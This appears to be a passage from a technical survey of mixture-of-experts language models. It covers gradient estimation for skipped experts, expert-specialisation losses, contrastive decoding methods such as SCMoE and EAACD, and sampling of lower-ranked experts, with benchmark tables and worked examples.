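Comparing whole routes for every token would take a lot of compute in full training. Running every expert is the most direct way to get the missing information. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) does this throughout training, then runs only a few experts when the model is in use. This approach loses the reduction in training compute that mixture-of-experts models are meant to provide. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) introduced SparseMixer, an early method for estimating the missing part of the gradient without running every expert.

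Using a stand-in for each skipped output takes less computation. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses a running average Êⱼ of each expert's past outputs. When an expert does not run, the method adds this average to the layer's output, weighted by the expert's softmax share. The gradient for a skipped expert is then πⱼ d · (Êⱼ − y), which at least depends on what the expert typically outputs.

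Panda and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model this way on 320 billion tokens, with one of eight experts running per token. It needed 9 per cent fewer tokens than a standard model to reach the same perplexity, but training ran about 2 per cent slower. The router's gradient does not account for all of the benefit, since the model did worse when they used the averages only to compute gradients and left them out of the layer's output.

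The stand-in is also the same for every token, so it cannot show that a skipped expert suits one token better than another. Panda and colleagues argue that the errors average out to zero, but the average covers only tokens that the router sent to the expert, and the expert may behave differently on other tokens.

*DenseMixer*, a 2025 conference submission, runs the skipped experts on each token during further training of an existing model and uses their real outputs to calculate the router's gradient. These outputs do not affect the prediction or update the skipped experts' weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this raises training compute by 46 per cent.

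In OLMoE, the average score rose from 35.44 with standard training to 38.35. Running all the experts but keeping the standard gradient gave only 36.12, so most of the gain seems to come from the improved gradient. This gradient is still approximate, because d describes the effect of small changes to the layer's output, and replacing a whole expert can change that output a lot.

*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (October 2026) presents a method that avoids running extra experts by choosing routes at random during training, with probabilities set by the router. It shows that the loss on one sampled route is enough for a gradient estimate that is correct on average. Unlike a stand-in, this estimate uses the true loss of the route that ran. The method still doesn't compare two routes for the same token, so the router has to learn which routes are better from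 many separate trials.

### Matching routes to what experts can do

Other methods try to make the selection itself reflect each expert's abilities. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with no router. Every expert performs a small first part of its calculation, and the model ranks the experts by the length of the resulting vectors (their activation norms). Only the top k experts finish the calculation. The method assumes that an expert responds more strongly to input it can handle well.

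Activation strength is not a reliable guide to which experts to use in a model that did not select experts that way during training. Lv, Xie and colleagues removed the routers from two existing models and selected experts by activation norm instead. With the best choice of norm, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 70.35 to 66.66 per cent in Mixtral, but from 78.20 to 38.03 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE.

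At 732 million parameters, all eight versions trained with this method from the start beat the best standard model, but by only 0.06 to 0.75 points. Giving the standard model a much larger router did not close the gap. The method selects experts using a measurement from every expert on every token, which a standard router lacks. But the gate weights come from a softmax over only the selected norms, so the prediction loss still has no gradient for the norm of a skipped expert. An expert with a strong activation may also make a bad prediction.

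The extra calculations become expensive as the number of experts grows. In a model with 64 experts per layer, Lv, Ma and colleagues found that this method took 1.6 times as long to train as a standard model. Their alternative, the expert-router coupling loss, keeps the router and tests the experts on its rows instead of on real tokens. It treats each row, with a little random noise, as a typical token for its expert and feeds it to all n experts. Let M[i, j] be the activation norm of expert j on the row of expert i, and let cᵢ = αM[i, i] be the limit that expert i's response to its own row sets for the other responses. The loss is

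(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ([M[i, j] − cᵢ]₊ + [M[j, i] − cᵢ]₊)

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term applies when another expert responds too strongly to expert i's row, and the second when expert i responds too strongly to another expert's row. Take two experts and α = 1. Expert 1 has a norm of 2 on its own row and 2.5 on expert 2's, while expert 2 has norms of 3 on its own row and 1.5 on expert 1's. Only expert 1 breaks a constraint, by 0.5, and dividing by n² = 4 gives a loss of 0.125.

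This takes n² small calculations regardless of the number of tokens in the batch, and it added 0.2 to 0.8 per cent in training overhead. A smaller α forces experts to differ more. The best α was 1 with 64 experts and 0.5 with 256. Smaller values lowered accuracy, so making experts more distinct does not always improve a model.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that load balancing sends tokens to unsuitable experts, which makes the experts more alike and leaves the router with less basis for choosing between them. They add an orthogonality loss, which penalises experts that run for the same token if their outputs point in similar directions, and a variance loss, which rewards the router for giving an expert high weights on some tokens and low weights on others.

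The orthogonality loss covers only the experts that run, and the variance loss covers only gate weights, so neither measures what a skipped expert would have predicted. Lv, Ma and colleagues also object that orthogonal vectors are easy to find in high dimensions, so orthogonal outputs need not reflect a useful division of labour. Part of the accuracy gain may come from offsetting the balancing term, since accuracy also improved in Guo and colleagues' own tests when they removed all the extra losses, including that term.

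The table gives average benchmark scores for the methods in this subsection and the previous one whose papers report them. Each row uses different benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared between rows.

| Method | Model | Standard training | With the method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-average outputs | 2B, from scratch | 42.2 | 43.4 | Panda and colleagues |
| Real outputs of skipped experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B, further training | 67.2 | 68.8 | *DenseMixer* |
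| Selection by activation norm | 4B, from scratch | 48.1 | 49.8 | Lv, Xie and colleagues |
| Expert-router coupling loss | 15B, from scratch | 45.8 | 47.0 | Lv, Ma and colleagues |
| Orthogonality and variance losses | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuning | 34.5 | 39.5 | Guo and colleagues |

Higher benchmark scores could come from better experts, better routes or both. A direct test would be to train matching models with and without each method, then compare their default routes with equal-compute alternatives, as Yoon and colleagues did. If a method improves routing, the default routes of the model trained with it should rank higher against those alternatives on fragile tokens.

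## Contrasting strong and weak routing to choose the next token

Unchosen experts might also be useful in a finished model, without further training. Shi and colleagues found that Mixtral's predictions diverge sharply when every layer runs a lower-ranked expert. They reasoned that these poor predictions could help identify which tokens to avoid. Their method, Self-Contrast Mixture-of-Experts (SCMoE), runs the model once with its default routing and once with poorer routing, then favours tokens that score higher in the first run than in the second.

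### Contrastive decoding

SCMoE is a form of contrastive decoding. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method using two separate models, a strong one and a much smaller, weaker one from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M. Small models tend to make the same kinds of mistake as large ones, such as repetition, but more often. Subtracting the weak model's log-probabilities from the strong model's therefore penalises tokens whose high probability comes from these shared tendencies.

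Subtraction alone can reward absurd tokens. In one example, the strong model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the weak model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the difference in log-probability was about 10.6, much higher than for any sensible continuation. Subtraction can also penalise obvious tokens. Both models gave the last part of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was close to zero.

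Li, Holtzman and colleagues dealt with both problems by allowing only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the strong model. This excludes "NetMessage" and, where the strong model is nearly certain, leaves only its top token.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to reasoning problems and rewrote the formula in terms of logits. They used Meta's LLaMA-65B, which has no mixture-of-experts layers, as the strong model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the weak one. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0 to 56.8 per cent.

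### How SCMoE scores a token

SCMoE uses O'Brien and Lewis's formula but gets both predictions from the same model. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. Run the text so far with default top-2 routing to get the strong logits.
2. Run the same text with a weaker form of routing to get the weak logits. In the main tests, this was rank-2 routing.
3. Exclude every token whose strong logit is below the highest strong logit plus ln α.
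4. Score each remaining token v as z(v) = (1 + β)z_strong(v) − βz_weak(v), and choose the token with the highest score.

Shi and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the cutoff is again a tenth of the leading token's probability. β controls the strength of the contrast. The score can also be written as z_strong + β(z_strong − z_weak), so the contrast raises a token's score when its strong logit is higher than its weak one.

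Suppose the model is solving the dance-practice problem from earlier and has written "1 + 2". The right next token is "+", because Saturday's two hours are still missing, but "=" is tempting. With β = 0.5 and some invented logits, the scores are:

| Token | Strong logit | Weak logit | Adjusted score | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| "+" | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.7 | yes |
| An absurd token | 2.0 | −8.0 | 7.0 | no |

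Greedy decoding would choose "=". SCMoE chooses "+", but only because the cutoff, 5.0 + ln 0.1 = 2.70, excludes the absurd token, which would otherwise have had the highest score.

The weak run helps here because it gives the right token, "+", a logit of only 3.0. If that logit were 4.8, the adjusted score for "+" would also be 4.8, and "=" would score higher. Unchosen experts can therefore contribute to SCMoE through their mistakes, but any correct knowledge they add to the weak run lowers the right token's score.

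Because of the cutoff, SCMoE also chooses the same token as greedy decoding whenever the leading token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, since no other token can then reach a tenth of that probability.

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the benefit to extrapolation. If a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, then applying O'Brien and Lewis's formula to models of sizes N_strong and N_weak gives exactly the logits of a larger, hypothetical model with N_strong × (N_strong / N_weak)^β parameters. For the LLaMA pair with β = 0.5, the hypothetical model would have about 430 billion parameters.

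The linear assumption often fails in practice, and it can make the method pass over obvious answers. If both models give a high probability to the obvious answer "bees", but only the strong one also gives some probability to "invertebrates", the contrast may favour "invertebrates". SCMoE's two runs use the same model at the same size, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the same idea does. If a prediction improves from the weak run to the strong one, moving it further in the same direction may improve it again.

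### Results on Mixtral

Shi and colleagues compared SCMoE with greedy decoding and several other methods, each at its best setting for each benchmark:

| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | MBPP | HumanEval | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.79 | 72.83 | 46.20 | 33.54 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic routing | 61.11 | 74.41 | 47.80 | 38.41 | 1.09 |
| DoLa | 49.96 | 71.04 | 33.00 | 12.80 | 1.06 |
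| Contrast with Mistral-7B | 62.24 | 74.45 | 45.20 | 35.98 | 1.43 |
| SCMoE | 66.94 | 76.29 | 48.80 | 41.46 | 1.30 |

Dynamic routing runs experts in order of score until their combined share passes a threshold, so the number of experts varies by token. DoLa, which contrasts predictions from different layers, did badly, partly because Mixtral often failed to stop writing when using it.

SCMoE has the best score on all four benchmarks. The gain on GSM8K is 5.15 points, or 68 of 1,319 problems, which is about four times the standard error of a single score. The gain on HumanEval is larger in points, at 7.92, but amounts to only 13 of 164 problems.

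The method increased generation time by 30 per cent when Shi and colleagues generated 512 tokens with one request at a time. It probably increases the amount of calculation by more, about 57 per cent. The default run uses 13 billion parameters per token, and one expert in every layer accounts for about 5.6 billion of them, so a rank-2 run, with one fewer expert per layer, adds roughly 7.4 billion. The delay could be longer on a server that handles many requests at once.

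SCMoE still needs much less computation than self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, a vote over five ordinary samples solved 66.87 per cent of the problems, one fewer problem than SCMoE solved with a single answer. The two methods can also be combined. With 20 samples, the vote scored 75.59 per cent with ordinary sampling and 78.31 per cent with SCMoE.

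Part of this last gain could come from the cutoff, which stops the model from sampling unlikely tokens, because the ordinary samples were drawn without it. O'Brien and Lewis tested the cutoff without the contrast on LLaMA-65B and found no benefit once they took votes over many samples, so it is unlikely to explain the gain on Mixtral either.

Shi and colleagues do not expect SCMoE to help on tests such as MMLU, where a model picks an answer without writing out its reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis's results from contrasting separate models support this. LLaMA-65B scored 63.4 per cent on MMLU with contrast, with β at 0.5, and 63.5 per cent without it. On GSM8K, contrast did not consistently help when the example solutions in the prompt left out the working. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, it lowered accuracy from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent.

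The gains on mathematics may not come from better arithmetic either. O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors in 100 GSM8K answers. Contrast reduced the number with a missing step from 22 to 20 and those with a misunderstanding from 24 to 21, but increased arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. These counts are small, but the score on a separate test of bare multiplication and subtraction also fell slightly, from 58.4 to 57.6 per cent. If SCMoE works the same way, it may help more with choosing the next step, as in the "+" example, than with calculating the result.

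### The effect of β

Shi and colleagues tried five values of β and reported the best one for each benchmark. With rank-2 routing as the weak side, the full results were:

| Benchmark | β = 0 (greedy decoding) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.79 | 62.62 | 65.96 | 66.94 | 64.37 | 64.29 |
| StrategyQA | 72.83 | 73.93 | 75.28 | 76.29 | 76.16 | 75.59 |
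| MBPP | 46.20 | 48.80 | 47.40 | 45.00 | 42.60 | 41.60 |
| HumanEval | 33.54 | 39.02 | 39.63 | 41.46 | 39.63 | 38.41 |

A β of 0.5 works best on three benchmarks but scores 1.2 points below greedy decoding on MBPP. MBPP does best with a β of 0.1, which improves GSM8K only slightly. The headline figures therefore overstate the gains a user could expect from a single β.

With β at 0.3, SCMoE still beats greedy decoding on all four benchmarks, by 4.17, 2.45, 1.20 and 6.09 points, so choosing β after seeing the scores does not account for the whole benefit. The other methods in the comparison also had their settings chosen after the scores were known, including the contrast with Mistral-7B, which had the same five values of β.

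### Do the unchosen experts matter?

If SCMoE worked by using something specific to unchosen experts, it should work best when the weak run uses many of them. Shi and colleagues tried every rank for the weak run, and also one random expert per layer. The table gives the best score over the five values of β and includes their results with Mistral-7B.

| Weak side | GSM8K | StrategyQA | MBPP | HumanEval |
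|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 61.79 | 72.83 | 46.20 | 33.54 |
| Rank 1 | 63.91 | 75.81 | 45.40 | 37.80 |
| Rank 2 | 66.94 | 76.29 | 48.80 | 41.46 |
| Rank 3 | 67.02 | 73.40 | 47.60 | 39.63 |
| Rank 4 | 66.79 | 75.15 | 46.80 | 38.41 |
| Rank 5 | 64.82 | 75.28 | 45.40 | 40.85 |
| Rank 6 | 65.50 | 74.98 | 44.00 | 35.98 |
| Rank 7 | 66.26 | 74.63 | 43.40 | 36.59 |
| Rank 8 | 64.29 | 73.80 | 43.80 | 38.41 |
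| One random expert per layer | 65.13 | 75.55 | 46.40 | 38.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.24 | 74.45 | 45.20 | 35.98 |

Every version of the weak side improves on greedy decoding on GSM8K, StrategyQA and HumanEval. Unchosen experts make up 91 per cent of the experts in rank-8 runs and 46 per cent in rank-2 runs, but the rank-8 runs do worse on all four benchmarks. Using a random expert on the weak side raises the GSM8K score to 65.13 per cent, so that expert does not need to be carefully chosen.

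Rank 1 is the best test of whether contrast needs unchosen experts, because about 97 per cent of the experts in that run belong to the default route. Contrasting with that run still raises GSM8K by 2.12 points, StrategyQA by 2.98 and HumanEval by 4.26. The GSM8K increase is only 1.6 standard errors, so it is not strong evidence alone, but the three increases together suggest that contrast can help with almost no contribution from unchosen experts.

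In Shi and colleagues' test on DeepSeekMoE-16B, the weak side also used experts that the router would normally choose, running only the top one, two or three of the six in the default route. A few unchosen experts could still have run in later layers, where the hidden states had changed. Accuracy rose from 18.95 to 20.77 per cent on GSM8K, from 60.41 to 62.99 on StrategyQA, from 35.20 to 37.20 on MBPP and from 26.83 to 28.05 on HumanEval. These gains are small for the best of 15 settings, and the HumanEval gain amounts to two problems. To the extent that the gains are real, they come from running fewer of the usual experts on the weak side.

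The simplest explanation is that SCMoE benefits from contrast with a weaker predictor, whatever makes it weaker. LLaMA-65B gained 5.8 points on GSM8K from contrast with a small LLaMA model, slightly more than Mixtral gained from SCMoE, and neither LLaMA model has any unchosen experts. O'Brien and Lewis also used a 7-billion-parameter model at different stages of its training as the weak side. A version that had completed a tenth of its training raised LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score to 57.0 per cent, but the fully trained version lowered it to 49.9. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a variant that needs no second model. It produces the weak predictions using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely.

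Rank 2 beats rank 1 on every benchmark, by about 3 points on GSM8K, which could mean that unchosen experts add something useful. But rank-1 predictions are also very close to the default ones, so there is less to contrast. The best β on GSM8K and StrategyQA is 0.7 for rank 1 and 0.5 for rank 2, as expected if rank-1 predictions differ too little from the default.

Mistral-7B's predictions differ from the default slightly more than rank-1 predictions do, yet Mistral-7B is less useful as the weak side on all four benchmarks, so closeness cannot be the only factor. A rank-1 run may work better because it is a damaged version of the same network and exaggerates that network's errors, while Mistral-7B has errors of its own. Chang and colleagues argue that if the two models in a contrast were trained on different texts, subtraction can reverse the weak model's biases instead of removing shared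 mistakes.

A direct test would weaken Mixtral in several ways, such as adding random noise, using fewer default experts or using unchosen experts, and adjust the weakened versions until they all predicted equally badly. If contrasting with the unchosen-expert version still gave the best results, those experts' particular mistakes would matter. Shi and colleagues did not match their weak versions in this way.

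Unchosen experts can also help in the strong run. Shi and colleagues kept rank 2 as the weak run but used three experts in the strong run on GSM8K and four on the other benchmarks. Accuracy reached 68.92 per cent on GSM8K and 50.60 on MBPP, about 2 points above the standard method on each. It barely changed on StrategyQA, at 76.42, and did not change on HumanEval. On GSM8K, StrategyQA and HumanEval, the same number of experts had scored best on the same problems without contrast, so those three results are somewhat optimistic.

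### Contrasting experts in the last layer

In *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed EAACD, which contrasts experts in the last layer to reduce false statements. They had found that the experts running in the higher layers differ between true and false answers. But they had obtained the false answers to the same questions by telling the models to mislead, so the instruction itself may have caused some of the difference.

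EAACD obtains a separate next-token prediction from each expert in the last layer, then works as follows:

1. Group experts whose predictions are similar.
2. Score each expert's confidence, which is higher when its probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and when its logits are large.
3. Average the confidence scores in each group and add n/(km), where n is the number of experts in the group, k the number of experts and m the number of groups. The group with the highest total is the more reliable one.
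4. Hide the prompt tokens that receive the most attention, and run the less reliable groups again on the damaged prompt.
5. Subtract the combined logits of the less reliable groups from those of the more reliable one.
6. Mix the result with the model's original logits, giving it a weight of λ, the entropy of the original prediction divided by its largest possible value.

The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p ln p, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives three of them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 out of a maximum of 10.37, so λ is only 0.08. EAACD therefore intervenes strongly only when the model is very unsure.

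Fang and colleagues refer to "all k experts" of the last layer, which could mean every expert or only those the router selects. If they mean only the selected experts, EAACD does not use unchosen experts.

The question "What color is the sun when viewed from space?" illustrates the method. After "The sun is", the more reliable group gave a probability of 0.62 to "all", the start of the correct answer, and 0.34 to "yellow". The less reliable groups gave them 0.37 and 0.54. Hiding the word "sun" from the less reliable groups changed their probabilities to 0.01 and 0.68, which made the contrast much stronger.

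Fang and colleagues tested EAACD on LLaMA-MoE, which has no shared experts, and Qwen-MoE, which has them. They used HellaSwag, StrategyQA, the mathematics benchmark MathQA and three versions of FACTOR, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy. The averages below cover all six test sets.

| Method | LLaMA-MoE, average | LLaMA-MoE, StrategyQA | Qwen-MoE, average | Qwen-MoE, HellaSwag | Qwen-MoE, StrategyQA |
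|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.8 | 52.01 | 53.7 | 58.30 | 61.77 |
| SCMoE | 44.4 | 42.31 | 53.7 | 64.60 | 48.16 |
| EAACD | 55.5 | 54.15 | 60.6 | 77.50 | 62.29 |
| EAACD without hidden tokens | 53.9 | 50.34 | 59.8 | 77.10 | 61.94 |
| EAACD, grouped by router weight | 50.2 | 53.50 | 53.8 | 57.30 | 61.94 |

EAACD has the highest average on both models, and its 19.2-point gain on HellaSwag with Qwen-MoE is striking for a method that changes only the last layer. The evidence across benchmarks is less decisive, with p-values of 0.046 for LLaMA-MoE and 0.050 for Qwen-MoE in Fang and colleagues' significance tests against greedy decoding. EAACD also took 10 per cent longer than SCMoE on LLaMA-MoE and 26 per cent longer on Qwen-MoE.

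Most of the benefit remains when the less reliable groups see the full prompt, so most of it does not depend on damaging their input. This makes EAACD better evidence than SCMoE of useful differences between experts, because all the experts then work from the same hidden state and no errors build up through earlier layers. But Fang and colleagues did not report how well the more reliable group did without the subtraction, so some of the gain might come from ignoring the less reliable experts rather than from the contrast.

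The gain on LLaMA-MoE may also have little to do with experts. END, a decoding method that uses changes in predictions between layers, came within 2.6 points of EAACD on all three FACTOR sets.

Router weights were a poor way to form the groups. When Fang and colleagues split the experts into a higher-weighted half and a lower-weighted half, the average for Qwen-MoE fell to 53.8, almost the same as with greedy decoding. An expert's confidence and its agreement with other experts seem to be better guides to which predictions to trust, at least in this model.

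SCMoE does much worse on StrategyQA here than in Shi and colleagues' tests. It lowers accuracy by 9.7 points on LLaMA-MoE and 13.6 on Qwen-MoE, to below the 50 per cent expected from guessing yes or no. Such low scores suggest a problem with the settings or the form of the answers, not just weaker reasoning. They also show that SCMoE's gains on Mixtral do not automatically carry over to other models.

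### Training a router to subtract experts

SCMoE and EAACD subtract predictions after training, whereas *TC-MoE* (Yan, Bin and colleagues, 2025) trains models whose routers can subtract an expert's output inside a layer. Each expert E appears twice in the router's list, as E and as −E, with the same parameters. The list also has k empty options that output zero and require no computation. A layer with eight experts and k = 2 therefore has 18 options, and the router selects among them by score as usual.

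Experts A and C from the first section have outputs of (1, 0) and (−4, 1). If their gate weights were 0.731 and 0.269, ordinary routing would give an update of (−0.345, 0.269). If the router chose −C instead of C, the update would be (1.807, −0.269).

Subtraction matters only if the router uses the same expert with different signs for different tokens. If an expert always had a negative sign, training could get the same result by reversing the sign of its last matrix.

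Yan and colleagues first looked for signs that subtracting an expert's output could help in an ordinary model that runs two of eight experts. They reversed the sign of the outputs of active experts with gate weights below 0.2 and measured the change in loss. They concluded that about 40 per cent of these experts helped more with the sign reversed. This figure is uncertain because they reversed 20 outputs in every layer at once, so the change in loss cannot be attributed to any one expert. The formula in their appendix also gives a positive value when reversal raises the loss, but they interpret a positive value as a benefit. This may be a notation error.

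They then trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. With all the new options, the average over nine benchmarks rose by between 0.83 and 1.18 points in four comparisons. For one model with 2.3 billion parameters, they also tested the options separately:

| Options for each expert | Average experts run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | 2.00 | 48.71 |
| Add or subtract | 2.00 | 49.00 |
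| Add or leave empty | 1.81 | 49.23 |
| Add, subtract or leave empty | 1.82 | 49.54 |

Subtraction adds about 0.3 points whether or not the empty options are available. The empty options add about 0.5 points and also reduce computation. Yan and colleagues did not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the 0.3-point gain could be due to chance.

The trained router subtracted experts in about 4 per cent of its selections on Wikipedia text and 6 per cent on general web pages, and did so more often in deeper layers. Subtraction may therefore be useful for a minority of tokens. These rates cannot show how often subtracting experts would help in an ordinary model like Mixtral, because the experts here were trained to work with either sign.

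## Bringing lower-ranked experts into the selected set

SCMoE mostly uses lower-ranked experts to identify tokens to avoid. Two methods from 2026 instead run some of these experts in place of default ones, while keeping the total number of running experts about the same. Expert-Sample treats the experts below the top few as nearly interchangeable and picks among them at random, so that repeated attempts at a problem vary more. Counterfactual Routing treats some lower-ranked experts as underused specialists in rare facts and tries to run them more often.

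### Router scores below the top few

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, recorded router scores in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME-120, a set of 120 competition mathematics problems. They converted the scores into softmax shares over all 128 experts, ranked the experts for every token and layer, and averaged the shares at each rank. The average share falls by more than 3.9 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5, but by less than 1.5 points from rank 5 to rank 32. By default, the model selects the top eight experts, so the cutoff is in the flat part of the curve. Three other fine-grained models had curves of the same shape, usually with two to four experts having clearly higher shares than the rest.

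The curve is flat in percentage points, but the ratios between shares can still be large. Suppose the expert at rank 5 has a share of 2 per cent and the expert at rank 32 has 0.8 per cent. They are only 1.2 points apart, but if both ran, the expert at rank 5 would have 2.5 times the gate weight. Averaging across tokens can also hide sharp drops. If the scores fall steeply after rank 6 for one token and after rank 12 for another, the average curve will fall more gently at both ranks.

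A router can also score two experts almost equally even though they would change the hidden state in quite different ways. Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, compared the outputs of experts that run for the same token in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.043, so the outputs were nearly at right angles. They compared only chosen experts, but these include ranks 5 to 8, which are in the flat part of the curve, where scores are similar.

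### Running half the experts

Chen and colleagues first ran five fine-grained models with half their default number of experts. With greedy decoding, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and AIME-120 stayed about the same. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from two of the models, using five of the usual eight experts in Qwen3 and four of the usual six in Ling-Lite-1.5, which has 64 experts per layer. This time, pass@n fell well below its normal level. They concluded that the top-ranked experts do the model's core reasoning and that the other selected experts widen the range of solutions it tries.

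A small loss of ability could produce the same pattern. If a model solves a hard problem in 3 per cent of its attempts, greedy decoding will usually fail on it whether or not the extra experts run. If halving the number of experts cuts the success rate to 1 per cent, pass@1 on that problem falls by two points, but pass@64 falls from 86 to 47 per cent. The lower half of the route may therefore make each attempt at a hard problem slightly better without making the attempts more varied. Comparing the success rate of single samples on the hard problems would help to tell these explanations apart.

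### How Expert-Sample fills the last slots

Expert-Sample keeps the top of the route fixed and randomises the rest. At each layer, for a model that normally runs k experts, it works as follows:

1. Keep the highest-ranked experts, up to half of k plus one.
2. Fill the remaining slots from the experts ranked next, down to rank 4k, using Gumbel-top-k sampling.
3. Give every running expert its original softmax share, rescaled so that the gate weights sum to 1.

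In Qwen3, this keeps ranks 1 to 5 and draws three experts from ranks 6 to 32. There are 2,925 possible draws for each token at each layer, and only one gives the default route.

The sampled experts have limited influence, because Expert-Sample can replace three of the eight experts while changing less than a quarter of the gate weight. In the invented example, ranks 6 to 8 have shares of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 per cent, and under default routing they receive 23 per cent of the total gate weight. If Expert-Sample instead draws ranks 10, 17 and 30, with shares of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 per cent, those three receive 17 per cent, and the top five rise from 77 to 83 per cent.

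Chen and colleagues combined Expert-Sample with ordinary token sampling at a temperature of 0.7, with almost no effect on generation speed. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3's pass@32 rose from 85.4 to 91.9 per cent, a gain of 13 of the 198 questions. They also tested best-of-N selection, in which a separate model scores the sampled answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 32 answers per question, accuracy rose from 59.1 to 62.6 per cent, a gain of seven questions.

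The pass@32 result is weak evidence of better reasoning, because GPQA-Diamond questions have four options. Thirty-two random guesses would include the right answer 99.99 per cent of the time, so pass@32 can rise just because the answers are more varied. More varied guesses are less likely to explain the gain in best-of-N selection, because the scoring model still has to pick the right answer, but that gain is only seven questions, about one standard error of a single score.

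The wider results are more convincing. Expert-Sample raised best-of-N accuracy in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, by 4.28 points on average. Four of the benchmarks are mathematics tests, where guessing rarely works because, for instance, an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

### Stability on problems already solved

Chen and colleagues tested whether the added variety made the models less reliable. They ran each model five times on every AIME-120 problem with ordinary sampling and kept the problems it solved at least four times, which left 79 for Qwen3 and 31 for Ling-Lite. Over 32 further runs, Expert-Sample lowered the success rate on these problems by 0.1 points in Qwen3 and not at all in Ling-Lite. Raising the token-sampling temperature to 1.3, the usual way to get more varied answers, lowered it by 2.6 points in Qwen3 and 2.1 in Ling-Lite.

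Expert-Sample also solved 4 of the 13 problems that Qwen3 had failed to solve in 32 ordinary attempts, and 6 of the 47 that Ling-Lite had failed to solve. This comparison favours Expert-Sample because Chen and colleagues chose problems that ordinary sampling had already failed to solve. Another 32 ordinary attempts might have solved a few as well. High-temperature sampling is a fairer comparison, and it solved 1 of the 13 for Qwen3.

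The stability depends on keeping the top experts. When Chen and colleagues kept fewer than half of the default experts, both models did worse on the problems they usually solved and gained little on the difficult ones. The size of the pool mattered much less. In Ling-Lite, the success rate on the usually solved problems stayed between 89.2 and 89.9 per cent as the pool grew from the top 12 experts to the top 42 of 64.

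An earlier method that randomises the whole ranking supports the same conclusion. In *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, Zibakhsh, Samragh and colleagues (2025) added Gumbel noise to every expert's score, including those at the top, and averaged the predictions from several noisy routes. Noise temperatures above 0.5 consistently worsened results, whereas Expert-Sample works well at 1.0. The comparison is rough, because the two groups mostly tested different models and used the noisy routes for different purposes. With milder noise, averaging 32 routes gave OLMoE the perplexity that a scaling formula predicts for a model 1.5 times as large. Routes that include lower-ranked experts must therefore make somewhat different errors, because averaging them would otherwise bring no gain.

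Tail experts are not interchangeable with the experts above them, however. Abbasi and colleagues designed BASE for servers that answer many users at once. It loads only a few experts per layer, so some of a token's default experts may be missing. In one test with Qwen3 they loaded ten experts for 16 simultaneous requests and compared three ways to handle the gaps:

| Treatment of a missing expert | Average of four benchmarks | GSM8K (200 problems) |
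|---|---|---|
| Leave the slot empty | 74.20% | 86.0% |
| Run the token's next-ranked loaded expert at its own weight | 76.45% | 88.0% |
| Give the missing expert's full weight to the most similar loaded expert | 27.49% | 36.0% |

Lower-ranked experts helped slightly when weighted by their own scores. The results were disastrous when Abbasi and colleagues gave a missing expert's full weight to a loaded expert, even though they chose the substitute for its similarity to the missing one. Expert-Sample avoids this problem because each sampled expert's weight depends on its own share.

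It is still unclear whether Expert-Sample benefits from what the sampled experts have learned. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by adding random vectors to each layer's output, matched in size to the changes the sampled experts cause. If that raised pass@n just as much, the gain would come from random variation rather than from what the experts have learned.

### How Counterfactual Routing selects experts

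In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice among lower-ranked experts matters a great deal. In their account, common patterns dominate training, so routers give high scores to generalist experts and low scores to specialists that hold rare facts. They call an expert "dormant" when it gets a low score for one token despite being important for others. A model could then store a fact in its parameters and still answer wrongly because the expert holding it did not run.

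Hu and colleagues run such experts more often with a method called Counterfactual Routing. It needs no training, but it starts with an analysis of 1,000 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They call the 10% of these tokens with the highest loss "hard" and the 10% with the lowest loss "easy", and use both groups to decide how many experts each layer should run and which ones to favour.

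To set the layer budget, they enlarge the output of one layer by 10 per cent and measure how much the loss rises on hard and on easy tokens. The ratio of these two rises is the layer's score, R. Dividing by the result for easy tokens is meant to cancel the larger effect that changes in early layers can have. The number of experts that layer l runs is then

kₗ = round(K · Rₗ / Σⱼ Rⱼ)

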